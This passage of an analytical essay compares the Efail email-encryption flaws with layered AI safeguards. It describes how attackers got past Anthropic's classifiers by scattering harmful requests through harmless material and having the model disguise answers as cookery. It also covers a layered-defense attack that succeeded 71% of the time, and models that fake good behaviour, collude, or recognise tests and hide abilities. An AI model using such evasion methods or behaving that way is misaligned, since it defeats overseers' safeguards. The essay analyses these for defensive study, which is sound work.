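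Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, applied the same worry to guards at nuclear sites. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the American government to post more of them. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could reduce security, for three reasons. An extra component can introduce a fault that brings down all the others, which engineers call a common-mode error. Guards may become less careful because they expect their colleagues to catch what they miss. And people who feel well protected may take more risks.

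Some invented numbers show how the first of these can happen. Suppose each guard has a 10% chance of missing an intruder, independently of the others, and a 1% chance of secretly working for thieves, and that one corrupt guard is enough to let them in. With *n* guards, the chance of a theft when thieves try is

1 − (1 − 0.1ⁿ)(0.99)ⁿ

That comes to 10.9% with one guard and 3.0% with two, then rises slightly to 3.1% with three and to 4.0% with four. The second guard helps a great deal, but after that intruders have so little chance of slipping past that the guards themselves are the main danger.

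Sagan's argument drew replies. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that guards affect each other's performance and thought the problem extended well beyond nuclear sites. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a mechanism would work under stated assumptions, but not how often it operates at real sites. By contrast, Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, complained that an earlier article in *Risk Analysis*, the journal that had published Sagan's, overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy.

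Leveson and colleagues sensibly distinguish random failures from design mistakes. Backups work well against random failures of single parts, provided the parts are loosely coupled. They do little against design mistakes and can encourage overconfidence. The managers who launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather in 1986 relied partly on a second rubber seal behind the first, but the failure of the first seal led the second to fail.

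Efail was a design mistake in this sense, and a second email program built the same way would have leaked the same message. Otherwise Sagan's argument fits Efail poorly. He wrote about adding guards to do the same job, but decryption and display do different jobs, and neither is a backup for the other.

### Whether "interaction" explains the failure

A sceptic can object that almost any failure in a machine with more than one part involves an interaction, so calling it an interaction only renames it. Leveson and colleagues, who share much of Perrow's outlook, raise a version of this objection against him. Perrow charted whole industries by their complexity and coupling. His chart puts nuclear weapons and aircraft in the dangerous corner, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Manufacturing is in the safest corner, although it includes oil refineries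 and chemical plants, which have many accidents.

In a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, Perrow himself admits that he may have judged how tightly coupled a system was partly from how often it failed, and that he had "no way to avoid this possible circularity". Leveson and colleagues propose looking at the design first. The designers of air traffic control, for instance, divided the sky into separate sectors and kept aircraft far apart so that a controller has time to correct a mistake, which makes the system less tightly coupled than it may look.

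In the case of Efail, anyone can inspect an email program's design to see whether it puts several parts of a message on one page, without knowing whether the program has ever leaked. The explanation also led to a repair that could have failed. Schwenk, Brinkmann and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigation of Attacks on Email End-to-End Encryption*, trace direct exfiltration to "context-unaware" decryption, meaning that a program decrypts an encrypted text wherever it finds it. The same diagnosis covers a different attack that needs no request for a remote picture, in which the victim replies to an innocent-looking email and unknowingly quotes a hidden decrypted message.

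Their proposal is to tie each message to its surroundings. Authenticated encryption can compute its tag from additional material that isn't itself encrypted:

tag = MAC(k, c, d)

Here k is the secret key, c is the ciphertext and MAC is the function that computes the tag. The new element is d, a description of the message's structure and of headers such as the sender's address. If an attacker puts the ciphertext into a new email, d changes, the tag no longer matches and the program does not decrypt the message. Schwenk and colleagues built this into Enigmail and found that it stopped the published attacks they tried. They also sent messages through eleven mail providers to test whether ordinary delivery would cause false alarms, and only Outlook.com altered messages enough to do so.

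This is good evidence that "interaction" can describe something real. But it doesn't settle what was to blame, because the repair is a change to the encryption. Someone who blames the parts can reply that the encryption was defective all along, since it protected a message's content but not its place in the email.

Programs that join the same components in the same way but don't leak, because one component is sound, would be evidence against the combination view. The altered-ciphertext attack offers something close to this. Several OpenPGP programs decrypted messages and displayed web-style content much as the vulnerable ones did, but they refused to show a message that failed its integrity check. Poddebniak and colleagues add that blocking every network request would stop their attacks but leave the old encryption's own weakness in place, because an attacker could tamper with an encrypted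 attachment and have it leak data later, with no email program involved. The combination view therefore explains direct exfiltration well but explains the altered-ciphertext attack only in part.

Schneier's forecast of more such flaws is a weaker test, since it would have been surprising if none had turned up. In *Content-Type*, Ising, Poddebniak and colleagues (2023) reported one. They found that MIME combined with IMAP, the protocol that email programs use to fetch mail from a server, can reveal to an attacker whether a message decrypted successfully.

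### Flaws without an owner

Researchers usually report a flaw to the company that makes the product, and the threat of publication pushes the company to fix it. Schneier pointed out that this works badly when a flaw affects dozens of products, and worse when it involves "communities without clear ownership", such as the one around OpenPGP. The makers of email programs responded to direct exfiltration with various fixes that Schwenk and colleagues judged only partly effective. A careful sender couldn't make up for this, because she doesn't control the program her correspondent uses.

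GnuPG's developers said the bug was not theirs. Schneier called this "arguably true, but irrelevant" and added, "They should fix it." A commenter on his blog asked what they could possibly do, given that GnuPG decrypts whatever it receives and has no information about the program that will use the result.

Leaks from altered messages could be prevented by withholding the text when the integrity check failed. GnuPG instead reported an error and left the decision to the calling program. Poddebniak and colleagues considered both this behaviour and Enigmail's to be within the OpenPGP standard, so a message could leak even when both programs followed the standard. GnuPG was well placed to prevent such leaks for every email program that relied on it. It could not prevent direct exfiltration, because it received only the intact encrypted message and not what the attacker had put around it.

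## The view that the parts were at fault, and how email was repaired

The developers of GnuPG blamed the email programs. *Efail press release* (Hansen, 2018) set out the official position of the GnuPG team and of Gpg4win, which packages GnuPG for Windows. They called the researchers' paper misnamed, because it described an attack on "broken email clients that ignore GnuPG's warnings". GnuPG had supported the MDC, OpenPGP's older integrity check, since 2000. It printed a large warning when the MDC was missing or didn't match, and an email program that then hid the message would leak nothing. On this view, there was nothing wrong with joining decryption to a display, and the makers of the programs that had a bug should fix it.

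The statement covered only OpenPGP. S/MIME had no integrity check, so S/MIME programs had no warning to ignore. The teams referred to "the Efail attack" in the singular, but their remedy works only against attacks that alter the ciphertext.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, blamed a different part, GnuPG. In *Was the Efail disclosure horribly screwed up?*, a post on his blog Cryptography Engineering, he wrote that it was "very much at fault" because it released decrypted text before reporting that the text had failed its check. The GnuPG statement inadvertently shows this in its sample output for a message with no MDC, where the decrypted text appears above the warning.

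Green allowed that the design may have been reasonable when GnuPG adopted it, but he criticized the team for keeping it after email programs had repeatedly misused it. He also thought the dispute over OpenPGP drew attention away from S/MIME, which did far worse in the tests and probably had more users in companies. S/MIME is the best example for the view that the parts were at fault, because the defect was in the standard itself.

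### Whether GnuPG could have held the text back

Koch had explained his position to the researchers in November 2017. Since 2015, GnuPG had reported an error, not just a warning, when a message in a modern cipher such as AES arrived without an MDC, so he held that Enigmail was at fault if it showed the message anyway. He closed the matter in December. In April 2018 a developer of another email program sent him a later version of the paper with the names removed. The GnuPG team discussed it and saw nothing to do, partly because they couldn't tell which developers needed help.

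He gave a fuller technical defence years later, after two researchers reported that GnuPG still enforced its integrity check wrongly. His reply is in GnuPG's *Encrypted Message Malleability Checks are Incorrectly Enforced Causing Plaintext Recovery Attacks* (2025), an entry in the project's bug tracker. A command-line tool often feeds its output straight into another program. It can't tell whether the data was good until the end, and by then it can't take back what it has already written. A graphical program can wait for the result of the check before it saves or shows anything.

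This is a good reason not to withhold a whole-disk backup until it has been checked, but a weaker one for an email, which usually fits easily in memory. *AEAD Decryption*, a message to the mailing list of the OpenPGP standard's developers, describes a compromise. The sender's program cuts a long message into chunks and gives each its own tag, so the recipient's program can check and release one chunk at a time. An attacker can still cut the message short between two chunks. The writer thought this much less harmful than altered text, but a commenter on GnuPG's tracker argued that a cut at the right point can be as dangerous as any other change. For example, cutting "Pay him on Friday unless he has already had the money" after "Friday" removes the condition.

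Green and the GnuPG team could both be right, because either program alone could have stopped the leak of altered messages. Andrew Gallagher, a contributor to GnuPG's mailing list, suggested that people stop arguing about whose job it was and fix both programs.

Another contributor, Martijn, doubted that altered ciphertext was much of a threat in practice. He had spent a lot of time testing S/MIME and had never managed to make an email program send decrypted text to an outside server. He agreed that nobody expects an attacker to be able to modify encrypted content, but called the real impact "overblown". When he asked the Efail team whether the attack had worked in a real-life situation, he got no real answer. He thought direct exfiltration was serious but was the fault of the email programs.

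His failed attempts are weak evidence against the team's results, because he didn't name the programs he tried and a tester can fail for many reasons. But his question about real-life use was fair, since the team had not identified any victims.

### The repairs to Enigmail and GnuPG

The GnuPG team's account assumes that Enigmail could recognise the warnings it ignored. For some messages it could not do so reliably.

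Enigmail ran GnuPG as a separate program and read what it printed. GnuPG printed fixed status lines for other programs and ordinary sentences for people. When a message used an older cipher and had no MDC, the status lines reported a successful decryption, and the warning appeared only in a sentence for people. Patrick Brunschwig, Enigmail's developer, explained on Enigmail's bug tracker that he couldn't depend on this sentence, because it changed with the user's language and might change between versions of GnuPG.

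Gallagher replied that a rough check was better than none. Brunschwig gave in, "despite my aversion for such hacks". Enigmail 2.0.4 tried to always run GnuPG in English, and it discarded the decrypted message if one particular sentence appeared in GnuPG's output. Enigmail had already issued an earlier patch for Efail, which Green had warned might not fully solve the problem. One remaining gap was messages encrypted with older ciphers.

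The new version also stopped some users from reading their own mail. Brunschwig told the mailing list that he had received five complaints about this within 12 hours of the release, probably involving old messages. One user on the tracker was still receiving new mail without an MDC from a correspondent whose software he couldn't change, and asked why a big warning wasn't enough. Another wanted to know how to open "vast archives" of encrypted email. Gallagher answered, correctly, that such messages had never been safely encrypted by the standards of the past decade, but this didn't help people who needed to read them. Five complaints is a small number, but they came before many users had upgraded, and they show why developers had preferred warnings for so long.

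GnuPG changed too. In *GnuPG 2.2.8 released (CVE-2018-12020)*, Koch (2018) announced on 8 June that a missing MDC would now cause a hard failure with every cipher. Users could turn the failure back into a warning with a special option, which he told developers never to apply automatically. GnuPG would also add an MDC to every message it encrypted, whatever the user's preferences. So within four weeks the project had made much of the repair that Green wanted. The error was now much harder for an email program to miss, though GnuPG still wrote out text before checking the whole message.

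The same release repaired a different flaw, which Marcus Brinkmann had found. Under some settings, an attacker could write a message that made GnuPG print false status lines among the real ones. An email program that read them might show a forged signature as valid. Programs that used GnuPG's own library to read the status lines were safe, as were those that received them through a separate channel. Koch rightly treated the flaw as a bug in GnuPG, but it did harm only because other programs learned about signatures by reading GnuPG's printed output. That practice had also made Enigmail's repair awkward.

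### Thunderbird closes its tags

Neither of these repairs affected direct exfiltration, which Thunderbird's developers had to stop in the code that assembles a message. Bucksch (2018), in *Parse HTML to make sure that tags and attributes are properly closed*, explains the change. Thunderbird had been copying the HTML of each part onto the page unchanged. The new code reads each part as a complete document and writes it out again with every tag and quotation mark closed before starting on the next part. An image address that an attacker leaves unfinished in the first part can therefore no longer take in the decrypted text that follows.

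Bucksch called this a workaround. He thought the correct solution was to put each part in its own frame, which would also stop other kinds of attack. But ordinary frames would have given every part its own scroll bar, and Firefox, whose code Thunderbird uses, had never implemented the kind that would not. The developers chose the workaround, which they could finish quickly.

Changing one component stopped the published attack without any change to the encryption or the display, which someone who blames the parts can count as support for their view. But the faulty component was not a safety layer. Copying untidy HTML onto a page does little damage unless part of it is secret, so it is hard to explain what was wrong with the old code without mentioning decryption.

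### New versions of the two encryption standards

Version 4.0 of the S/MIME specification, by Schaad and colleagues, appeared in April 2019. It includes a message type called authEnveloped-data, which uses authenticated encryption. According to Gillmor and colleagues, this type has the same structure as the older encrypted type and differs only in whether an attacker can alter the ciphertext predictably.

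The new type does not protect messages that people have already sent. CipherMail pointed out in 2026 that old ciphertext stays malleable. An attacker who copied an S/MIME message in 2015 can still alter it today, and the attack may work if the recipient's program accepts the old type. *S/MIME 4.0 Message Specification* (Ramsdell and Turner, 2026), a July draft of a further revision, keeps authEnveloped-data.

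OpenPGP took longer to repair. Koch had predicted in 2017 that a new encryption mode would take at least three years to come into use, and wrote that people held strong opinions about which mode to choose. The revised standard, by Wouters and colleagues, came out in July 2024. If an attacker may have altered the data, a program must give a clear error and should not release the data to the user, according to Brockmeier's (2026) summary of the standard in *Responses to gpg.fail*, an article for the technology site LWN.

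In standards of this kind, "must" is an obligation, while "should" allows exceptions. The wording was controversial. *AEAD Decryption* objected that an earlier draft was too lenient because it let programs release text even when a modern integrity check had failed. Bruce Walzer took the opposite view in a July 2022 message quoted in *Replacing the OpenPGP Encryption Mode is Harmful and Pointless*. He wanted programs to finish decrypting, hand over the result and then report its status, and he acknowledged that few people agreed. His rule would suit someone trying to rescue a damaged archive, but in an email program it would permit the order of events that let altered messages leak.

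### One security status for each message

The most direct response to Efail is RFC 9787, guidance that Gillmor and colleagues published in August 2025. It covers what an email program does with a message before and after decryption, and it applies to both standards.

They call anything that encrypts or signs the material inside it a cryptographic layer. A message that the sender signed and then encrypted has two layers, one inside the other. The layers that wrap the whole message, with nothing else between them, form its envelope. A layer anywhere else is "errant". For example, an email might contain a greeting, a signed photograph and a closing line. The signature is errant because it covers only the photograph. The email program should show all three pieces but mark the email as unprotected, even though the signature is valid.

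This discards true information about the photograph, but Gillmor and colleagues prefer it because most users can't keep track of several kinds of protection in one email. For example, they consider it nearly impossible to show readers the difference when one paragraph of an encrypted and signed message has an extra signature of its own. They want each message to have a single status, such as unprotected, verified or confidential. The mail program has to show that status where the message can't alter it, as a browser keeps its lock icon outside the web page.

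If an errant layer is encrypted, the program should still decrypt it, because the user wants to read it, but must not "merge or splice it together with any other part". Gillmor and colleagues give direct exfiltration as a reason for this rule. Replies must not quote the decrypted text either, which blocks the later attack in which a victim's reply leaked a hidden message. If a protected message refers to a picture on an outside server, the program must either refuse to load the picture or stop treating the message as protected.

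For messages with weak encryption, the program must warn the user and must not describe the message as encrypted. It may also refuse to decrypt the message. Gillmor and colleagues suggest considering the message's age. If experts knew by 2005 that a method was weak, a program might open a message from 1995 with a warning but quarantine one from 2015 as a likely attack. This would have caused Enigmail's users less trouble than a blanket refusal. But it requires trustworthy evidence of a message's age, and an attacker can put any date at the top of an email. The date the program first received the message would be safer.

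Read literally, these rules would let a program decrypt a weakly encrypted message, warn the user, mark the message as unprotected and load its pictures. The label would be accurate, but loading the pictures could still send the text to an attacker who had altered the message. The examples of weak encryption include OpenPGP's old format without an integrity check and S/MIME with very short keys. They don't include ordinary S/MIME with CBC, the malleable method that Efail exploited.

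The guidance has no specific rule for a message that mixes OpenPGP and S/MIME, though its general rules would cover some cases. If an S/MIME message contains an OpenPGP block beside other material, the block is errant, so it doesn't affect the message's status and its text stays separate. If a layer from one standard directly wraps a layer from the other, both seem to belong to the envelope, but every example in the guidance with several layers uses only one standard.

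Gillmor and colleagues also advise mailing lists and other systems that resend messages not to add their own encryption or signatures. They expect these layers to confuse recipients, who can't treat them as the original sender's protection. Adding a layer can therefore leave people less sure how a message was protected, even if every layer works.

The document is guidance rather than a binding standard. When it was published, most email programs with encryption did not follow it.

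### Flaws found since Efail

Later research found more ways for encrypted email to fail, many of which had little to do with weak ciphers. Gillmor and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Müller, Brinkmann and others, *"Johnny, you are fired!"*, which showed that email programs could display forged signatures as valid. Some forgeries worked because programs checked signatures even in badly structured messages.

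Lexi Groves and Liam Wachter presented the largest recent set of flaws in Hamburg in December 2025. According to the summary of their talk, CCC's *To sign or not to sign* (2025), they had expected decades-old security software to be mature and well audited, but found that it wasn't. heise's *39C3* reports 14 flaws in four programs and classifies them all as programming errors rather than weaknesses in the underlying methods. Brockmeier counts 11 that affected GnuPG. Their possible consequences ranged from forged signatures to an attacker running code on the victim's computer.

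These findings support blaming the parts if heise's classification is right, but that classification is a little too neat. Brockmeier also describes a problem with one of OpenPGP's formats for signing readable text that could let an attacker replace the text while the signature still appeared valid. GnuPG's developers had long advised against the format but kept it because too many other systems relied on it.

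One of the reported flaws reopened the 2018 argument. Groves and Wachter found that GnuPG still processed an altered message and released text from it. An attacker could also make GnuPG report an "invalid packet" instead of warning of manipulation. Koch marked the report as not a bug, because GnuPG does report that decryption has failed and a user who carries on has given up the protection. In the tracker entry, GnuPG's stated reason for the milder wording is that users would get used to the strong warning if it also appeared for messages that were merely cut short. The commenter who had objected about shortened messages replied that users should not get used to the milder one either.

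Jacob Bachmeyer at first played down many of the findings on a security mailing list, but he changed his mind about this one after Groves explained it. Groves accepted that some of the attacks needed a gullible user, but she thought software should protect people from their mistakes, and she admitted that one trick would have fooled her. Koch considered only the memory error serious, which GnuPG had fixed in its newest version in November.

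Peter Gutmann, another participant in the discussion, blamed complexity. GnuPG starts other programs, runs background services and has many options that change between releases. Efail's critics treated GnuPG as a single part, but its developers have to treat it as a combination, so whether a flaw lies in a part or in a combination depends partly on where one draws the boundary.

### What better encryption leaves open

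The main objection to blaming the encryption is that direct exfiltration would have worked even if the encryption had been perfectly repaired. A 2026 flaw in Thunderbird shows this, because the attack didn't depend on any weakness in the encryption. Mozilla (2026) announced that the program could again leak decrypted OpenPGP text. When a user asked it to decrypt a message embedded in another email, the outer email's styling still applied to the decrypted text, and a hostile sender could use that styling to extract the text. The user also had to allow remote content, and Mozilla rated the danger moderate.

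Closing the tags in 2018 had stopped one piece of content from running into the next, but it had not isolated the decrypted text from the rest of the page. Even Bucksch's preferred solution might not have been enough, because the encrypted block was inside a text section rather than in its own part. Five months earlier, Gillmor and colleagues had advised programs either to leave such a block encrypted or to create a separate part for its text.

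CipherMail's gateway had a related weakness. An attacker could send it a message that placed her own unencrypted text next to a genuine OpenPGP message, and the gateway would join the two after decryption. The MDC couldn't detect this because it covers only the encrypted portion. The gateway now delivers the original ciphertext instead of joining the two.

People who blame the parts can reply that the code that assembles messages is also a part, and was faulty in each of these cases. That is reasonable, and it gives developers something definite to fix. But people who make this reply give up most of the GnuPG team's original argument, that using an integrity check correctly would have been enough. The assembly code broke the rule that decrypted text must be kept away from everything else, and that rule makes sense only for a program that combines secret text with text from strangers.

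The evidence for blaming the parts is much stronger when attackers alter the ciphertext, because an enforced integrity check does stop those attacks. But repairs elsewhere are still needed while old S/MIME messages remain in use. CipherMail had offered a check for altered messages since 2018, but it was off by default and looked for only one sign of tampering. The 2026 version is on by default and looks for several. If it finds one, it removes references to outside servers from the decrypted message before passing it on.

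## The view that layers lower risk and shared weakness is the danger

Email developers responded to Efail by repairing particular components. AI developers have less hope of doing that, because nobody knows how to build a filter or a trained refusal that works every time. Most rely on defense in depth, expecting other safety layers to stop whatever one layer misses. People who take this view see combining safeguards as the remedy and worry mainly about a shared weakness that would let one attack through every layer.

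### Why AI developers use several layers

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence on AI risks, finds that developers still can't fully prevent their models from doing plainly harmful things, such as explaining how to commit a crime. One project crowd-sourced more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. The success rate of such attacks has been falling but is still fairly high. The report concludes that preventing some harms may take several safeguards together, for example a model trained to refuse, filters on its input and output, and a monitor. It compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which each miss some infections but together can prevent a great many.

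The large AI companies reason in much the same way. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind appeals to it in its plans against misuse. Developers layer safeguards because each technique has limitations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025).

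Dung and Mai use numbers to show the attraction of combining techniques. A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time are individually much worse, but if their failures are independent and harm requires all ten to fail, the risk is one in ten billion. If the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, and the developer would have done better with the single technique.

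So how much layers lower risk depends almost entirely on their independence, which the 2026 survey includes in its definition of defense in depth. A mask and a vaccine work in quite different ways, but two AI filters that a company has trained on similar examples may work in much the same way.

### What Anthropic's filters achieved

The best public measurements come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma and colleagues put two filters around a model, one that read the user's request and one that read only the model's answer. They trained both filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow. The system resisted universal jailbreaks well, which are single strategies that get past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. It also needed 23% more computing power and refused 0.38% of real users' requests,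 which made it awkward to deploy.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, attacked this system again and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, so that the input filter didn't flag it. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer, for example by referring to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings. A filter that checks the answer without the question may then classify it as cookery.

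Such tricks make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of a set of hard science questions right, but it got 32% and 49% under two attacks of this kind. The large gap between those two scores worried the researchers because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

To address this, they judged the answer together with the question. The new filter, which they call an exchange classifier, checks the request first, then reads the answer in batches alongside the request while the model is writing. A code word that looks innocent by itself is much easier to recognise next to the message that set up the code.

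This weakness was a gap between two filters that each saw half of the conversation. It doesn't quite meet the definition of a new failure path, because removing either filter would not have closed it. The team repaired it by replacing both filters with one, and attackers then succeeded less often, so what each layer could see mattered more than the number of layers.

To test the systems, Anthropic offered bounties to people who could get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the eight questions. An attack worked on a question if it produced an answer that met at least half as many grading criteria as an unguarded model's answer.

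| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old filters = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final version | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

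The large fall in cost is easy to believe, but the fall in vulnerabilities rests on small counts. At the old filters' rate, testers would expect about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time by luck. The three newer systems together had eight in roughly 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. That is better evidence that judging the answer together with the question helps. The comparison is still rough, because the systems guarded different Claude models and Anthropic changed the questions and bounties along the way.

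Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. But their own version of the old filters refused only 0.073%, so refusals fell less than this comparison implies.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of testing, no tester found an attack on the final version that answered all eight questions at that level of detail. Testers had found four such attacks on the old filters, after an average of 27 hours each. But a result like this depends on who does the testing. The bounty hunters also found no such attack on the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

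### Two filters that don't make two layers

In the two-stage version, a small classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the suspicious ones, about 10% of the traffic, to a larger classifier. The system refuses only if the larger one also flags the exchange. An attacker therefore needs to evade only one of the two classifiers, rather than both as in the usual layered defense.

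Suppose, for illustration, that two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks, independently. If either can block an exchange, 1% of attacks get through, compared with 19% if both have to flag it. Cunningham and colleagues limited these extra misses by setting the first classifier, which is cheaper to run, to flag the vast majority of attacks in their earlier test data. They could tolerate many false alarms at that stage because each one only triggers a closer look. The second classifier mainly saves money by allowing the first one to be crude.

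The final version replaces the low-compute classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the model has already done most of the computing. When the probe's score is high, an external classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

The researchers also checked whether the probe and the external classifiers make the same mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe's scores agreed less with those of an external classifier than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers, and it cost less to run. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same attacks they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights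 did nearly as well. This is good evidence that a layer is more useful when its mistakes differ from those of the other layers.

### Where alignment techniques overlap

Dung and Mai asked a similar question about training methods. They looked at seven techniques for making AI systems safe:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and developers train it towards the ones they prefer.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, following written principles.
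- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** developers find and change patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system that explains and answers questions but pursues no goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits hard tasks into easier ones for weaker AI systems, then trains them on the combined result.

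They then named seven conditions that might defeat a technique and argued case by case which techniques each one threatens. Their written analysis is summarized below.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail |
|---|---|
| Safety costs more than developers will pay | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate is unclear |
| AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, Scientist AI |
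| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering, iterated amplification |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate, iterated amplification; Scientist AI is unclear |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
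| Judging work is about as hard as doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models apply their safety training in dangerous ways in new situations | All except Scientist AI |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization are the cheapest to use with today's models, but they share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone is very risky. They want more research on using debate and representation engineering together, because those two share only the last condition. More generally, they think researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in unusual conditions to a more reliable one that fails when the others do.

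They also favour Scientist AI and iterated amplification for having the fewest failure conditions. This preference is less well supported, because their summary table and their text disagree on three of the 49 combinations. In the text, iterated amplification has four failure conditions, more than the two for representation engineering.

Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and it doesn't measure how often techniques would fail together. Two techniques can share a condition and still fail in different cases. Some of the conditions are very broad. "Dangerous generalization" covers a large part of what can go wrong with any trained model, so it isn't surprising that six techniques share it. The paper is about training methods, so it doesn't directly estimate the overlap between the filters, permissions and displays in an AI deployment pipeline.

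### Adding shared weaknesses and new paths to the arithmetic

The numbers below are hypothetical. Suppose each of three layers misses 10% of attacks. If the layers are independent, together they let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that a fifth of each layer's misses are common to all. Then 2% of attacks pass every layer, however many there are. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that gets through *n* layers is

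P(n) = c + (1 − c) × ((m − c) / (1 − c))ⁿ

Here m is the share that each layer misses, 0.1, and c is the share that all of them miss, 0.02.

| Number of layers | Attacks that get through if misses are independent | Attacks that get through if a fifth of misses are common |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.65% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.00% |

With three layers, the shared misses mean that the system lets through about twenty times as much as it would if the layers failed independently. These misses account for nearly everything that still gets through, so a fourth layer of the same kind would help very little. The developer would do better to find out what the 2% have in common.

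A new failure path changes the sum in another way. Let q be the chance that an attack succeeds through a path that exists only because someone added the latest layer. The total is then

1 − (1 − P(n)) × (1 − q)

In the earlier example of independent layers, two layers let through 1% of attacks, and a third would cut that to 0.1%. But if the third layer also opens a path through which 1% of attacks succeed, the total is about 1.1%, slightly worse than with two. The third layer still works as intended, so a test of it alone would show a tenfold improvement.

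In this example the third layer is worth adding only if the new path it creates works less than about 0.9% of the time. With the common misses from the table, the limit falls to about 0.6%, because the third layer then prevents less of the leak. The two problems therefore make each other worse. Earlier layers can add much riskier paths and still be worth having. A second independent layer reduces the leak from 10% to 1%, so it would roughly break even if its new path worked 9% of the time. Sagan's warning about extra guards follows the same reasoning.

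All these percentages are calculated as if attacks arrived at random, but real attackers learn. Someone who discovers what the 2% have in common can send nothing but attacks of that kind, and someone who finds a new path can use it every time. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) reports that on one set of questions about catastrophic misuse, conventional attacks never got through the team's research pipeline of layered filters, while an attack designed for layered defenses succeeded 71% of the time.

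The arithmetic also holds only if every layer is switched on and working. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons that it had not noticed for eleven months. Other layers could make such a gap harder to spot, because they would still stop most attacks.

### When low risk doesn't come from the safeguards

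If a system with many safeguards has caused no catastrophe, the safeguards may have prevented one, or the system may have been unable to cause one. Anthropic relies on both kinds of reason in its *Risk Report* (2026) when it assesses the risk that its models pursue harmful aims of their own. It argues separately that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder misalignment. Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent catastrophic harm from a model that did have such severe misalignment.

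Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

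Limited capability also protects people, so the absence of disaster is weaker evidence that the safety layers people built are working. No one built this extra layer, and it gets thinner with each new model. The same progress could weaken the other layers, which is why Dung and Mai list very high capability as a condition that threatens five of their seven techniques.

Anthropic's separate claims may also share a weakness. The company lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that recognised a test could hide an ability in one evaluation and behave unusually well in another, so a single mistake about test awareness would undermine the evidence for both claims.

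### Whether the model leaves room for new failure paths

People who argue for layers often draw them as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident happening when the holes line up. The picture shows shared weaknesses well, as holes in the same place, but it can't show a layer that adds risk, because adding a slice never lets more through. The mathematics behind the picture has the same limit. Whenever three layers all fail, the first two have also failed, so the chance of all three failing can't be higher than the chance of the first two failing, however closely their failures are related. In such a model an extra layer can be useless, but it can't do harm unless someone adds a term like q or lets the new layer change how well the others work.

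So the view leaves new failure paths out of its model, though most people who hold it don't deny that these paths exist. The 2026 survey lists "system safety analysis", which can look for dangers that arise from interactions between subsystems, as one of many methods for analysing risk, not all of which will suit every developer. It lists defense in depth separately, among methods for reducing risk, so a developer could follow the advice on layers without ever doing the analysis. Dung and Mai ask whether techniques are compatible, meaning whether developers can use them in the same training process, but they don't consider whether one technique might give another a new way to fail.

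Attacking a complete system partly fills the gap. Anthropic's testers could use any route, so their results would include an attack that one of the filters had made possible, if it led to an answer about weapons. But they would not have earned a bounty for making an assistant leak a user's private email, so the vulnerability rates in Anthropic's tests don't measure that kind of harm.

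## Whether sound layers can make an unsound whole: results from cryptography

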